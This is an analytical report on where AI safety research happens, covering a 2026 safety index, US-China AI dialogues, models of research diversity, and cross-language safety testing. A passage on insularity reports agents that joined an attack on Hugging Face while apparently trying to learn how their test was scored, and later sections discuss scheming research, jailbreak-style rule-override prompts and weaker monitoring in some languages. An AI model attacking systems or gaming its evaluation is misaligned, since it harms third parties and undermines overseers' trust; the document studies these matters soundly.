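The most recent independent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. It covers nine companies, including Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators, relying mostly on published policies, research and company disclosures (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

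No company did well in the 2026 AI Safety Index. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, on a scale where a C is worth 2.0 and an A 4.0. DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral all got an F. Alibaba, Z.ai and Meta scored in between. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) found a similar gap between the same top three and the other companies, including American ones.

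The leading three all have large offices in San Francisco or London, which fits the argument that being near safety researchers helps. But xAI also grew in the Bay Area, surrounded by them, and did no better than DeepSeek, so proximity alone does not make a company listen to safety researchers.

The index is better at measuring disclosure than safety. A company that tests its models carefully but publishes nothing will get a low grade, and so will one that does no testing. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not. American reviewers may also miss documents that exist only in Chinese or that companies file with regulators, although that cannot explain the F for Mistral or xAI.

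Other evidence of what Chinese developers do is patchy. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that seventeen Chinese companies had made voluntary safety commitments by early 2025. Concordia AI has since covered Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3, which widens access step by step, and efforts by the makers of Kimi to curb its use in cyberattacks. ByteDance has created a top-level department for AI data and safety, but according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), it grew out of a data team, and its listed work is mostly sourcing, cleaning and checking training data. This work is useful but very different from testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

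### What outsiders can and cannot do

Foreign researchers can meet their Chinese counterparts fairly easily. Concordia's safety forum in Shanghai in July 2026 brought together Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report; the American sociologist Alondra Nelson; and Zhou Bowen, who heads Shanghai AI Laboratory. Foreign researchers can also write papers and compare test methods with Chinese scientists.

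Funding this work from abroad is harder. Since 2017 Chinese law has required a foreign non-profit to register an office with the police, or to file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner, before it can fund work in mainland China. These rules apply to the Astralis Foundation, which lists China among its interests, and would apply to any California donor who wanted to open a safety hub like Berkeley's in Hangzhou. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Those rules could also obstruct a grant of cloud computing to a laboratory in Beijing.

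Access to unreleased models is probably the hardest kind of access to get. There appears to be no public case of a Chinese developer giving a foreign evaluator a frontier model before release, as Anthropic did with Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2024.

Politics limits Chinese researchers too. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's goals for AI create "serious constraints" on companies and scientists, and that parts of the state's idea of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and official usage extends it to political content, so a foreign group that helps to improve *anquan* testing might also help censors. Chinese groups do publish unwelcome findings about the industry as a whole, such as the weak safeguards in coding models. A Beijing non-profit would need more courage to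 accuse a national champion of hiding a dangerous result, and a foreign researcher there would not find it easier.

### What the dialogues have produced

Senior Chinese and Western scientists, among them Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, began discussing AI safety before their governments did, through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They first met in Britain in 2023, then in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025. In Beijing, the participants agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice, they asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies. In Shanghai, they asked developers to show that their systems are safe before deployment, with outside evaluation.

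The statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are not binding. Their clearest effect may be on vocabulary, since Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework and the Fudan study both use the term "red lines", although the idea was also circulating elsewhere. IDAIS called for emergency arrangements two years before the United States and China agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, but officials may have been responding to the incidents of summer 2026 rather than to IDAIS.

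The Biden administration had to press Beijing to discuss AI at all. Beijing's first response was "essentially a cold shoulder", according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived US–China talks on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue* reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected them to start within four to eight weeks. They started four months later, during trade negotiations in New York and Washington on 20–23 September. A Chinese commerce ministry briefing, reproduced in Wallstreetcn's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*, names Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng as leaders and places the dialogue within the trade talks. That gives it senior attention, but also ties it to a trade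 truce that runs only to 10 January 2027.

The September summit produced a regular dialogue and an agreement to set up the incident channel. The White House text, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a channel between the two countries would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and technical staff would have to run the system, perhaps within existing safety institutes. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely trigger. Chinese negotiators left such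 details for November, according to Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television. The November agenda, as reported in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, includes a common definition of "major risk", deadlines for reporting, and consequences for failing to report.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. Neither government has explained how this would work or who would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The second exchange was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Bessent had earlier said he expected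 it to cover testing before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the main obstacle may be a lack of agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, without which endorsement by leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". This is a good reason to want skilled safety staff in Beijing, whoever employs them. If an agent trained in Hangzhou attacks an American hospital, someone in Hangzhou will have to read its logs because no one in Berkeley will be able to.

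### Testing Chinese models from abroad

The best objection to basing safety work in China is that it may be unnecessary, because Chinese developers publish so many of their models. A researcher in London can download a DeepSeek model, remove its safeguards to see what it can do, examine its inner workings and publish the results. Most outsiders can do far less with an Anthropic or OpenAI model. The researcher also does not need the company's permission, which lowers the risk of capture.

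Researchers studying released models don't need to be near the developers. A team measuring whether Chinese models refuse to help with cyberattacks gains little by moving to Hangzhou, apart from colleagues who read Chinese.

But testing from abroad starts after a model's release, too late to delay it. Nobody can recall published parameters, so a dangerous capability discovered a week later stays available. Outsiders also cannot download a company's private models, its training data, or its records of what its agents did inside its network. METR needed such records from OpenAI to explain the Hugging Face attack.

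The supply of open models also depends on political decisions. In October 2026, Concordia AI analysed new Chinese export controls on AI and concluded that they would not end the release of open-weight models. Later rules might end it, however. Groups that depend on downloads would then lose their access all at once, and replacing it by building relationships in China would take years.

Testing open models abroad is a good substitute for research in China, but a poor one for influencing developers' decisions or helping during an incident. It is also easier to fund. A donor in London can pay a local laboratory to test every model DeepSeek publishes, but has few legal ways to support the people with the best chance of persuading DeepSeek to delay a model, who are mostly Chinese.

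## Whether researchers from more places produce better research

Access and influence are reasons to put safety researchers near particular companies, in Hangzhou as well as San Francisco. People who want to spread the field geographically also expect researchers from many places to notice problems that a group with one background would miss, and to keep working on ideas it would drop. If they are right, a funder who moves every good researcher to Berkeley will get worse research from the same people.

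The case that researchers from more places produce better research draws on mathematical models of how variety could help and on studies of how scientific teams have performed. Both are weaker support than the people who cite them tend to assume.

### Able problem-solvers and varied ones

The best-known model is the one that Hong and Page (2004) present in their paper *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. The model has 2,000 points on a circle, each representing a possible solution to a problem and having a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem-solver has a list of three different numbers, which are the distances she looks ahead. Someone with the list 1, 4, 11 first looks one point ahead and moves there if the value is higher. From wherever she is, she then looks four points ahead, then eleven, then one again, and stops when none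 of the three steps finds a higher value. Her ability is the average value of the points where she stops, across all starting points.

Hong and Page ranked 1,320 simulated problem-solvers, which differed in the distances, from 1 to 12, that they searched for a better solution. They then compared a group of the ten best with a group of ten chosen at random. Members of each group took turns, each starting where the last had got stuck, until nobody could improve on the result. Over 50 trials, the ten best averaged 92.56 and the random ten averaged 94.53. When the distances could be as long as 20, the gap widened, with averages of 93.52 and 96.08.

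Hong and Page argue that the best problem-solvers resemble one another and get stuck at the same points, while a random group usually includes someone who can get further. However, ability hardly varies in their model. In a run they describe in detail, the best individual scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3, so choosing a group at random lost little ability.

They also proved a theorem with four conditions:

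1. No problem-solver ever makes a solution worse.
2. None of them always finds the best solution alone.
3. At any point short of the best solution, someone in the population can find an improvement.
4. One problem-solver is better than all the others.

Under these conditions, a randomly drawn group will outperform an equally large group of the top performers if the groups and the pool of candidates are large enough.

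The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. The error is in the third condition, which in Hong and Page's formal version requires only that someone moves away from the point, even if the new point has the same value. Requiring that no two solutions have the same value fixes this.

Thompson shows how little is then left by imagining a population of only six distinct problem-solvers, with unlimited copies of each. A random group picked by fifty rolls of a die will almost certainly include all six, who together always find the best solution because the conditions guarantee it. Keeping the best fifty from 10,000 rolls instead gives fifty copies of the same person, who sometimes fails and gets no help from her copies. The random group does better because it contains all six, and no employer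 chooses between staff in this way.

Thompson reproduced the simulation's result, which does not depend on the theorem, but she disputes the explanation. Groups she built to be as varied as possible by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than the median of 200 random groups. This may be partly because the measure counts the lists 5, 6, 9 and 9, 5, 6 as completely different, even though searches using either list get stuck at the same points.

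The result also depends on a landscape in which the value of one solution is unrelated to the values of nearby solutions. On smoother landscapes, where good solutions tend to be near each other, groups of the best performers do better, although a larger pool of search methods can restore the advantage of varied groups. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (Reijula and Kuorikoski, 2022) replicated the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when.

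*When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reviews experiments with real groups. In that research, variety among members tended to matter more than individual ability when a group estimated a quantity, and ability tended to matter more when the problem was technical and hard. AI safety includes both kinds of work, such as estimating how much a model would help someone build a weapon and working out why a training method fails. The argument for variety is therefore stronger for risk assessment than for much laboratory research.

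### Communities that share less

Distance might also help by slowing the spread of mistakes. The philosopher Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) explores this with a model taken from two economists. In the model, doctors know that an old drug works half the time. A new drug works either slightly more or slightly less often, and they don't know which. It actually works 50.1% of the time. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new drug is better. If her belief is above 0.5, she gives the new drug to her next 1,000 patients, and otherwise she gives them the old one. She then updates her belief by Bayes's rule, using her own results and those of the doctors she is in contact with.

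Doctors learn nothing about the new drug while prescribing the old one, so if bad luck pushes every doctor's belief below 0.5, they all return to the old drug and no further evidence corrects them. Bad luck is common, because a drug that works 50.1% of the time will cure fewer than 500 patients in a batch of 1,000 about 46% of the time. When every doctor sees every batch, one unlucky batch misleads them all at once. When the doctors form a ring and each hears from only two neighbours, someone usually keeps prescribing the new drug long enough to show that it works. Zollman found that sparse networks reached the right answer more often and that dense ones agreed sooner.

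*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a much wider range of settings. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage over the fully connected network fell below two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. At that rate, a batch has fewer than 500 cures only about 5% of the time. Most of the advantage also disappeared in larger communities. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1% drug, the ring found the right answer in every run, taking 1,977 rounds on average, while the fully connected network found it in 99.12% of runs, taking 20 rounds on average. Isolation helped noticeably only when the community was small, each batch of data was small and the two options were nearly equal.

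Some questions in AI safety may meet those conditions. For example, a handful of teams study whether models hide their intentions, using small sets of test scenarios with results that are hard to interpret. But Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it would be odd to respond to a shortage of data by sharing less of it. They prefer stricter standards of evidence and stubborn researchers who keep testing an unpopular idea. A funder can support both in Berkeley, without spreading researchers across more places.

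Holman and Bruner studied networks in which some members only want to win the others over to their own view, and found that better-connected communities did better. This matters for AI safety because some of its researchers work for AI developers, which have a commercial interest in the answers.

Simulations give some support to the case for separate hubs. In *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019), groups did best in the long run when people who knew similar things were neighbours, because the network as a whole then kept a wider range of knowledge. Abilities were best mixed at every stage. If this carries over to real research, a few hubs that each develop their own approach would be more useful than a dozen offices repeating what Berkeley does. However, *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in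 collective learning* notes that empirical studies have found both positive and negative effects of diversity on performance.

### How shared errors add up

Many questions in AI safety, such as how likely an advanced system is to cause a catastrophe within ten years, cannot be tested in advance. On these questions policymakers rely on the combined judgement of experts, and an extra expert adds less if she makes the same mistakes as the others.

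Suppose *n* judges each make an error with variance *σ*², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *r*. The sum of the errors has variance *nσ*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rσ*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

*σ*² × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

As more judges join, the part of the variance that depends on *n* shrinks, but *r* does not. With a hundred judges and *r* = 0.3, the average has a variance of 0.307*σ*², the same as the average of 1/0.307, or about 3.3, independent judges. At *r* = 0.1, the hundred are equivalent to about 9. Adding another 900 judges at *r* = 0.3 barely raises the equivalent number, which can never exceed 1/*r*.

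With fifty of the hundred in a second hub and the correlation within each hub still at 0.3, the hundred are equivalent to 4.8 independent judges if the correlation between the hubs is 0.1. If it is 0.25, they are equivalent to only about 3.5, hardly more than before.

Outsiders can improve the average even if they are less accurate than insiders. Suppose a funder replaces ten of the original hundred with newcomers whose errors have twice the variance, are uncorrelated with the insiders' errors, and correlate at 0.3 with one another. The simple average then becomes as accurate as that of 3.9 independent insiders, up from 3.3. If the newcomers' errors also correlate with the insiders' at 0.3, the figure falls to 3.0. The newcomers help only because their errors are independent of the insiders', so less accurate outsiders who have learned to think like insiders make the average worse.

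Nobody appears to have measured *r* for AI safety researchers, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but not its size. The formula also applies only to averages, whereas one person's proof or repeatable test can let everyone else drop a shared mistake at once.

### What studies of scientific teams found

AlShebli, Rahwan and Woon (2018), in *The preeminence of ethnic diversity in scientific collaboration*, examined about a million multi-author papers, inferred the authors' ethnicity from their names, and counted citations within five years of publication. Of the five kinds of diversity they measured, ethnic diversity was most strongly linked to citations.

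To get closer to cause and effect, the study compared the most ethnically diverse tenth of papers with the least diverse tenth, matching them by year, field, number of authors, the authors' earlier impact and university ranking. The diverse papers had 10.63% more citations. The gain was only 3.37% when the study compared the more diverse half with the other half.

For individual scientists, the gain between the bottom and top tenths was much larger, at 47.67%. But selection probably explains much of it, since successful scientists attract collaborators from everywhere. AlShebli and her co-authors matched the scientists on career length, discipline, number of collaborators and university ranking, but not on their earlier impact. They also confirmed that highly ranked universities are more ethnically diverse. Matching on ranking partly corrects for this, but matching can't remove differences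 missing from the data, such as funding.

The economists Richard Freeman and Wei Huang reached a similar conclusion in 2015 from about 2.5 million papers by authors in the United States. Authors from the same ethnic group wrote together more often than chance would predict. The papers they wrote together appeared in less prominent journals and drew fewer citations, even after allowing for the authors' earlier records.

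The evidence on location, as distinct from ethnicity, is weaker in the field closest to AI safety. AlShebli and colleagues also measured the variety of institutions on each paper. In engineering and computer science, more variety was associated with slightly fewer citations, but the difference was within the margin of error.

Mejia, Elsamani and Kajikawa (2026), in *Disentangling the collaboration premium*, distinguished between where authors work and where their names suggest they come from. They studied 139,560 papers from 2021 to 2025 in six areas, including AI. An AI paper by an international team with names from several world regions was 1.96 times as likely to be among the most-cited 10% as a paper from one institution with names from one region. The ratio was 2.04 after adjusting for team size, so larger teams didn't explain the difference. For papers from one institution with names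 from several regions, the ratio was 1.24.

Mejia and his co-authors make no causal claim, and they did not adjust for prestige, funding or seniority. They treat citations as a measure of attention. Authors in two countries have colleagues in both who may read and cite their paper, whatever its quality. Earlier studies they review found that international teams combine existing knowledge more conventionally than other teams do. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that distant teams drew more early citations but produced slightly fewer breakthroughs.

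None of these studies measures whether findings are correct or useful, which matters more for AI safety than how much attention they get. Their results are compatible with a small benefit from mixed teams. They also concern the mix within a team, which a hub can provide without opening an office abroad. Mejia and his co-authors found that 29% to 40% of papers from single institutions had author names from more than one region.

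### Whether geography stands in for different thinking

Hong and Page distinguish identity diversity, such as differences in ethnicity or training, from functional diversity, which is differences in how people represent a problem and search for solutions. Of the two, only functional diversity affects performance in their model. They think geography plausibly shapes functional diversity, but warn that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict and less trust.

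Geography probably separates people's thinking less in AI safety than in older fields. A newcomer in Warsaw or Nairobi may learn the subject from a BlueDot Impact course, apply to MATS, read the same forum as everyone in Berkeley and ask Coefficient Giving for a grant. Her errors may correlate with those of Berkeley researchers almost as strongly as the errors of a newcomer who lives there. A researcher at Tsinghua with Chinese funders and colleagues is more likely to be independent, as is a sociologist or bank examiner in San Francisco who has never been part of the safety community.

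Evidence offered for a link between researchers' location and their perspective is often about something else, such as where their data come from. Brookings' *The case for promoting the geographic and social diffusion of AI development* argues for spreading AI work across the United States, partly on the grounds that "safe" and "aligned" AI needs a wider range of perspectives. One of its examples is a review which found that 71% of the patient data used to train certain diagnostic models came from California, Massachusetts or New York. That is a serious fault, but researchers in Mississippi would repeat it if they used the same data, and a Boston team could correct it by obtaining records from other states.

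Where people live predicts what they know better than it predicts how they reason. For example, someone who lives in Jakarta is more likely to know which scams are common there and what a local regulator can enforce. Where people live is also somewhat related to which problems they choose. In the fairness research described earlier, topics differed by country, though only modestly.

### The insularity criticism

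Critics who call AI safety insular mainly object to its shared funders, friendships and assumptions. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, which Coefficient Giving itself mainly funds, points to shared grant-makers and close social ties, and notes that many researchers publish on forums instead of in academic journals. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided academic venues, they often answered that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. The article warns that people in such a setting may mistake groupthink for truth.

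In a 2023 *Science* editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson made the related argument that the field's technical agenda could not answer the most important questions. They called for a sociotechnical approach, which studies AI systems together with the people and institutions that use them. That would require wider expertise, but not necessarily researchers from more countries. Hiring sociologists and lawyers in London would largely meet their request, but opening another office of machine-learning engineers in Singapore would not.

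The critics' specific claims about what the field gets wrong hold up to different degrees.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which computations inside a model produce its behaviour. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and to grant-makers. Google DeepMind has pulled back from part of this work, which gives some support to the claim that the field does too much of it. Transformer reports that specialists in language processing also complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore academic venues and rediscover existing methods. But the knowledge they missed was in other university departments, including some at Berkeley and Stanford, so distance does not explain why newcomers missed it.

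**Over-interpretation in scheming research.** Scheming means that a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In 2025, researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute compared research on scheming to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which scientists who hoped to find language in apes over-interpreted what they saw. The institute's researchers also noted that a small, overlapping group of authors had written most of the scheming papers. Their warning about method is fair, though the risk itself looks less speculative since hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that those agents were mostly trying to learn how their test was scored, which also illustrates why researchers should not assume a more sinister motive.

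Transformer lists the assumption that AI systems will be rational agents among the unsupported claims that LessWrong has historically endorsed. This is a fair criticism of much early theory, but it applies less well to current work, much of which consists of experiments on existing models.

In rough staff counts from 2025, nearly half of the posts are in policy, governance and advocacy, so the field does not ignore institutions and society. But the counts do not show how many of these staff have training in the social sciences, which is closer to what Lazar and Nelson asked for.

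Two of these criticisms came from people inside the hubs, in San Francisco and London. This supports the main reply to the insularity argument, that open debate and technical tests correct errors wherever people live. Forum discussions are often detailed and quick, while academic review has its own problems, including overworked reviewers who hand the job to ChatGPT. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world", and even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper.

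Insularity may also once have helped AI safety research. Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics considered work on AI alignment "very fringe". A small community that paid little attention to them kept working on it for years, much as a few isolated doctors keep prescribing the new drug in Zollman's model. If AI safety researchers had answered only to mainstream computer science in 2010, they might have given up.

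Open checking can work well, but it can be slow. Anyone with the data and code could have found the errors in Moretti's patent study, from any city, but Wiebe's correction appeared five years after the paper. Outsiders can't rerun an experiment on a model that a developer keeps private, and a former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Debate is also only partly open. Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, where much of the field publishes, but membership requires the trust of existing members, and the moderators don't consider a professional job in the field enough.

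A research community can also check every result carefully and still overlook a problem that none of its members has encountered. Adding researchers from other places could help most with these gaps. The best-documented example is that researchers test safeguards mainly in English.

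## What safety tests designed in English-speaking hubs miss

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests mainly with examples in English and a few other widely used languages, and the training carries over only partly to the rest. Several studies in the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) attribute this gap mainly to how little text in a language the model saw in its early training. Safety tests favor the same languages, so a researcher who checks a model only against a standard English list of harmful requests will miss that it answers differently in Telugu or Hausa.

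Most effects of a narrow perspective are hard to measure, but differences in a model's safety across languages are fairly easy to measure. A researcher can give a model the same request in two languages and compare the answers.

### The network's joint exercises

Governments began making such comparisons together in November 2024, through the international network of AI safety institutes. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial on a single model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute called the trial a proof of concept in *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

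The second exercise, in 2025, was much larger. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to Australia's Department of Industry (*Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025), and Singapore ran most of the tests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for English and nine other languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to make a model ignore its rules. A third model graded the answers as acceptable or unacceptable, then fluent speakers at the institutes graded them too.

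Human graders judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. Every language came within roughly 10% to 15% of the English result. Mandarin and Japanese lagged behind English, as Kiswahili did, so the problem is not confined to languages with little written text online. On privacy, English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and about 14% below for the other. The widest gaps were in resisting attempts to override the rules, where at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

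The human and machine graders disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in four languages, including English and Kiswahili. In most disagreements, including some in English, the answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful content, and the machine grader accepted it because of the warning.

The third exercise, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested AI agents in nine languages, this time including Hindi. Each language had 156 tasks in which an agent might commit fraud or leak sensitive information. The larger of two models handled 46% of the tasks safely on average and the smaller one 23%. English came out slightly ahead overall, but the order of the languages changed with the model and the type of risk. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 40% has a margin of error of about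 eight percentage points, so most differences between languages may be due to chance. The pass rate also mixes safety with competence, because agents failed if they did not complete a harmless task.

Two AI models graded the agents. One disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the AI graders were usually more lenient. Testers in the hubs increasingly need automated graders to keep up with the volume of tests, and a grader that works well in English may miss failures in Hindi.

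Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked for a later joint exercise and found none.

### Results from African and South Asian languages

The largest of the recent African studies is *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), by members of the African research network Masakhane and universities in several countries. For each of ten languages, the team had an AI model write roughly 500 situations specific to a country where people speak the language, with two harmless and two harmful requests per situation. Three native speakers labelled every request. The team then machine-translated the requests and had native speakers check the translations.

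Azime and colleagues first tested guardrail models, which screen the requests people send to a chatbot. They scored each model using F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model misses harmful requests or flags harmless ones. Nearly half of the models scored 53.1 or less. Because half the requests were harmful, a score of 53.1 is barely better than guessing.

They also scored the answers of ten chatbot models, with the following results for five of them, on a scale of 0 to 100:

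| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The gap is small for the best commercial model and very large for small open-weight ones. The top score deserves some caution because the grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, is closely related to the model that earned it. Azime and colleagues checked a sample of its grades with human graders.

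Many of the weaker models' answers to harmful requests were unhelpful only because the text was garbled or incomplete. A tester who counts every unhelpful answer as a refusal will therefore overestimate how safe a model is in Wolof or Oromo.

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell if a conversation breaks rules for how a chatbot should behave in a particular African country. The researchers started with questions that might draw harmful answers, written for a Google-led project by 155 professionals in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda, including doctors, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. They used GPT-5 to turn some of the questions into rules, then generated conversations that kept or broke them. The seven general-purpose models among the 15 tested had F1 scores between 94 and 99 when everything was in English. Their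 scores fell to between 69 and 88 when the conversation was in an African language, and to between 65 and 81 when the rules were too.

Abdullahi and colleagues conclude that English-centred benchmarks overestimate safety in other languages. Their figures support this, but measure the effect of language more than of culture, because the models handled the same African content almost perfectly in English once someone had written the rules down. Some of the drop in safety may also come from machine translation, although the team discarded translations that scored poorly on an automated check.

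The evidence for South and Southeast Asia is thinner. Outside the joint exercises, there is a small test by an independent researcher in Bengaluru, *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026). It put 75 harmful requests from a standard English benchmark to a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but it gave 35 out of 375 (9.3%) when the requests were machine-translated into Hindi, Bengali, Tagalog, Swahili and Yoruba. A program graded the answers, and no native speaker checked them. Because the 375 prompts are the same 75 requests in five languages, the result is less certain than the paper's significance test implies. It agrees in direction with the larger studies.

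### Harms that a translated test leaves out

Translating a test doesn't change which harms it covers. Gaikwad argues that a benchmark measures how thoroughly someone has searched a fixed list of harms, and that searching the list faster with an automated tester will never reveal a missing harm. His experiment can't confirm this because he took his requests from the English list. It shows a different problem, that requests for the listed harms succeed more often in other languages.

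In the joint exercises, Canada's institute graded the Cantonese answers and found that some prompts made no sense in Canada. One treated copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a copyright violation, but its Canadian copyright had expired in 2016. Vij and colleagues concluded that literal translation is not enough and that testers should adapt prompts to each culture. In the third exercise, Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, which made up about 6% of all tasks.

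Adan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from twelve African evaluation projects between 2022 and 2025. One of these, AfroBench, covered 64 African languages but adapted many of its tasks from English, so a low score may be due to the test as much as the model. Their study, which relies on documents and the judgement of three coders, makes a good case that tests designed elsewhere often fit African settings badly, but neither it nor any of the other studies measures how many harms those tests miss.

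### Everyday harm and catastrophic risk

Most of these results concern everyday harms such as fraud, loss of privacy and help with ordinary crime. Apart from a cybersecurity strand that Britain led in the third exercise, none of the teams set out to measure the dangers that worry most researchers in the hubs, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its operators' control.

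More testing in Africa would probably not change this at first. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 speeches and public statements by African governments and the African Union, along with about a dozen national AI strategies. The discussion of safety in these documents was overwhelmingly about near-term problems such as disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms and lost jobs. Morocco gave the most attention to the risks of advanced AI. A funder who cares only about catastrophes has less reason to pay for such testing than one who also cares about fraud against Kiswahili speakers.

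Language could still matter for catastrophic misuse, because a single serious failure may be enough and an average score can hide it. So far, poor language skills have offered some accidental protection. Among the ten models that Azime and colleagues compared, those with the largest safety gap between English and African languages mostly also had the largest gap in language quality, so they were less able to give useful help. That protection will weaken as models become more fluent. The best model was both fluent and nearly as safe as in English, which suggests that safety can improve along with fluency, though this is only one model. A model that writes excellent Hausa but is much less careful in it than in English would be dangerous, and detecting this requires testing each new model in Hausa.

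If a company uses one AI model to monitor its agents, and the monitor judges Hindi or Telugu less reliably, the company may also take longer to notice incidents when the agents work in those languages. The disagreement between graders in the third exercise makes this plausible, but none of these studies tested a working monitoring system, and their results have no bearing on scheming.

### What a hub team with translators could have found

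A team in London or San Francisco could have found most of the measured gaps by hiring translators and fluent graders. In the second exercise, Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages itself. The network tested Telugu and Hindi without an Indian member, and Canadian staff graded Cantonese and Farsi. Most of Abdullahi's team worked at universities in the United States and Germany. Gaikwad's test took about two hours on a laptop.

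Translators are less likely to add the harms that a test misses. Someone who translates an American question about tax fraud into Kiswahili will produce a question about American tax fraud. A good test of fraud in Kenya needs local knowledge, but the people who have that knowledge don't need to build the test themselves. Professionals in six African countries wrote the questions behind UbuntuGuard, and researchers elsewhere built the benchmark. This favours paying many people in many countries to write and check tests, which doesn't require a new research hub in each country.

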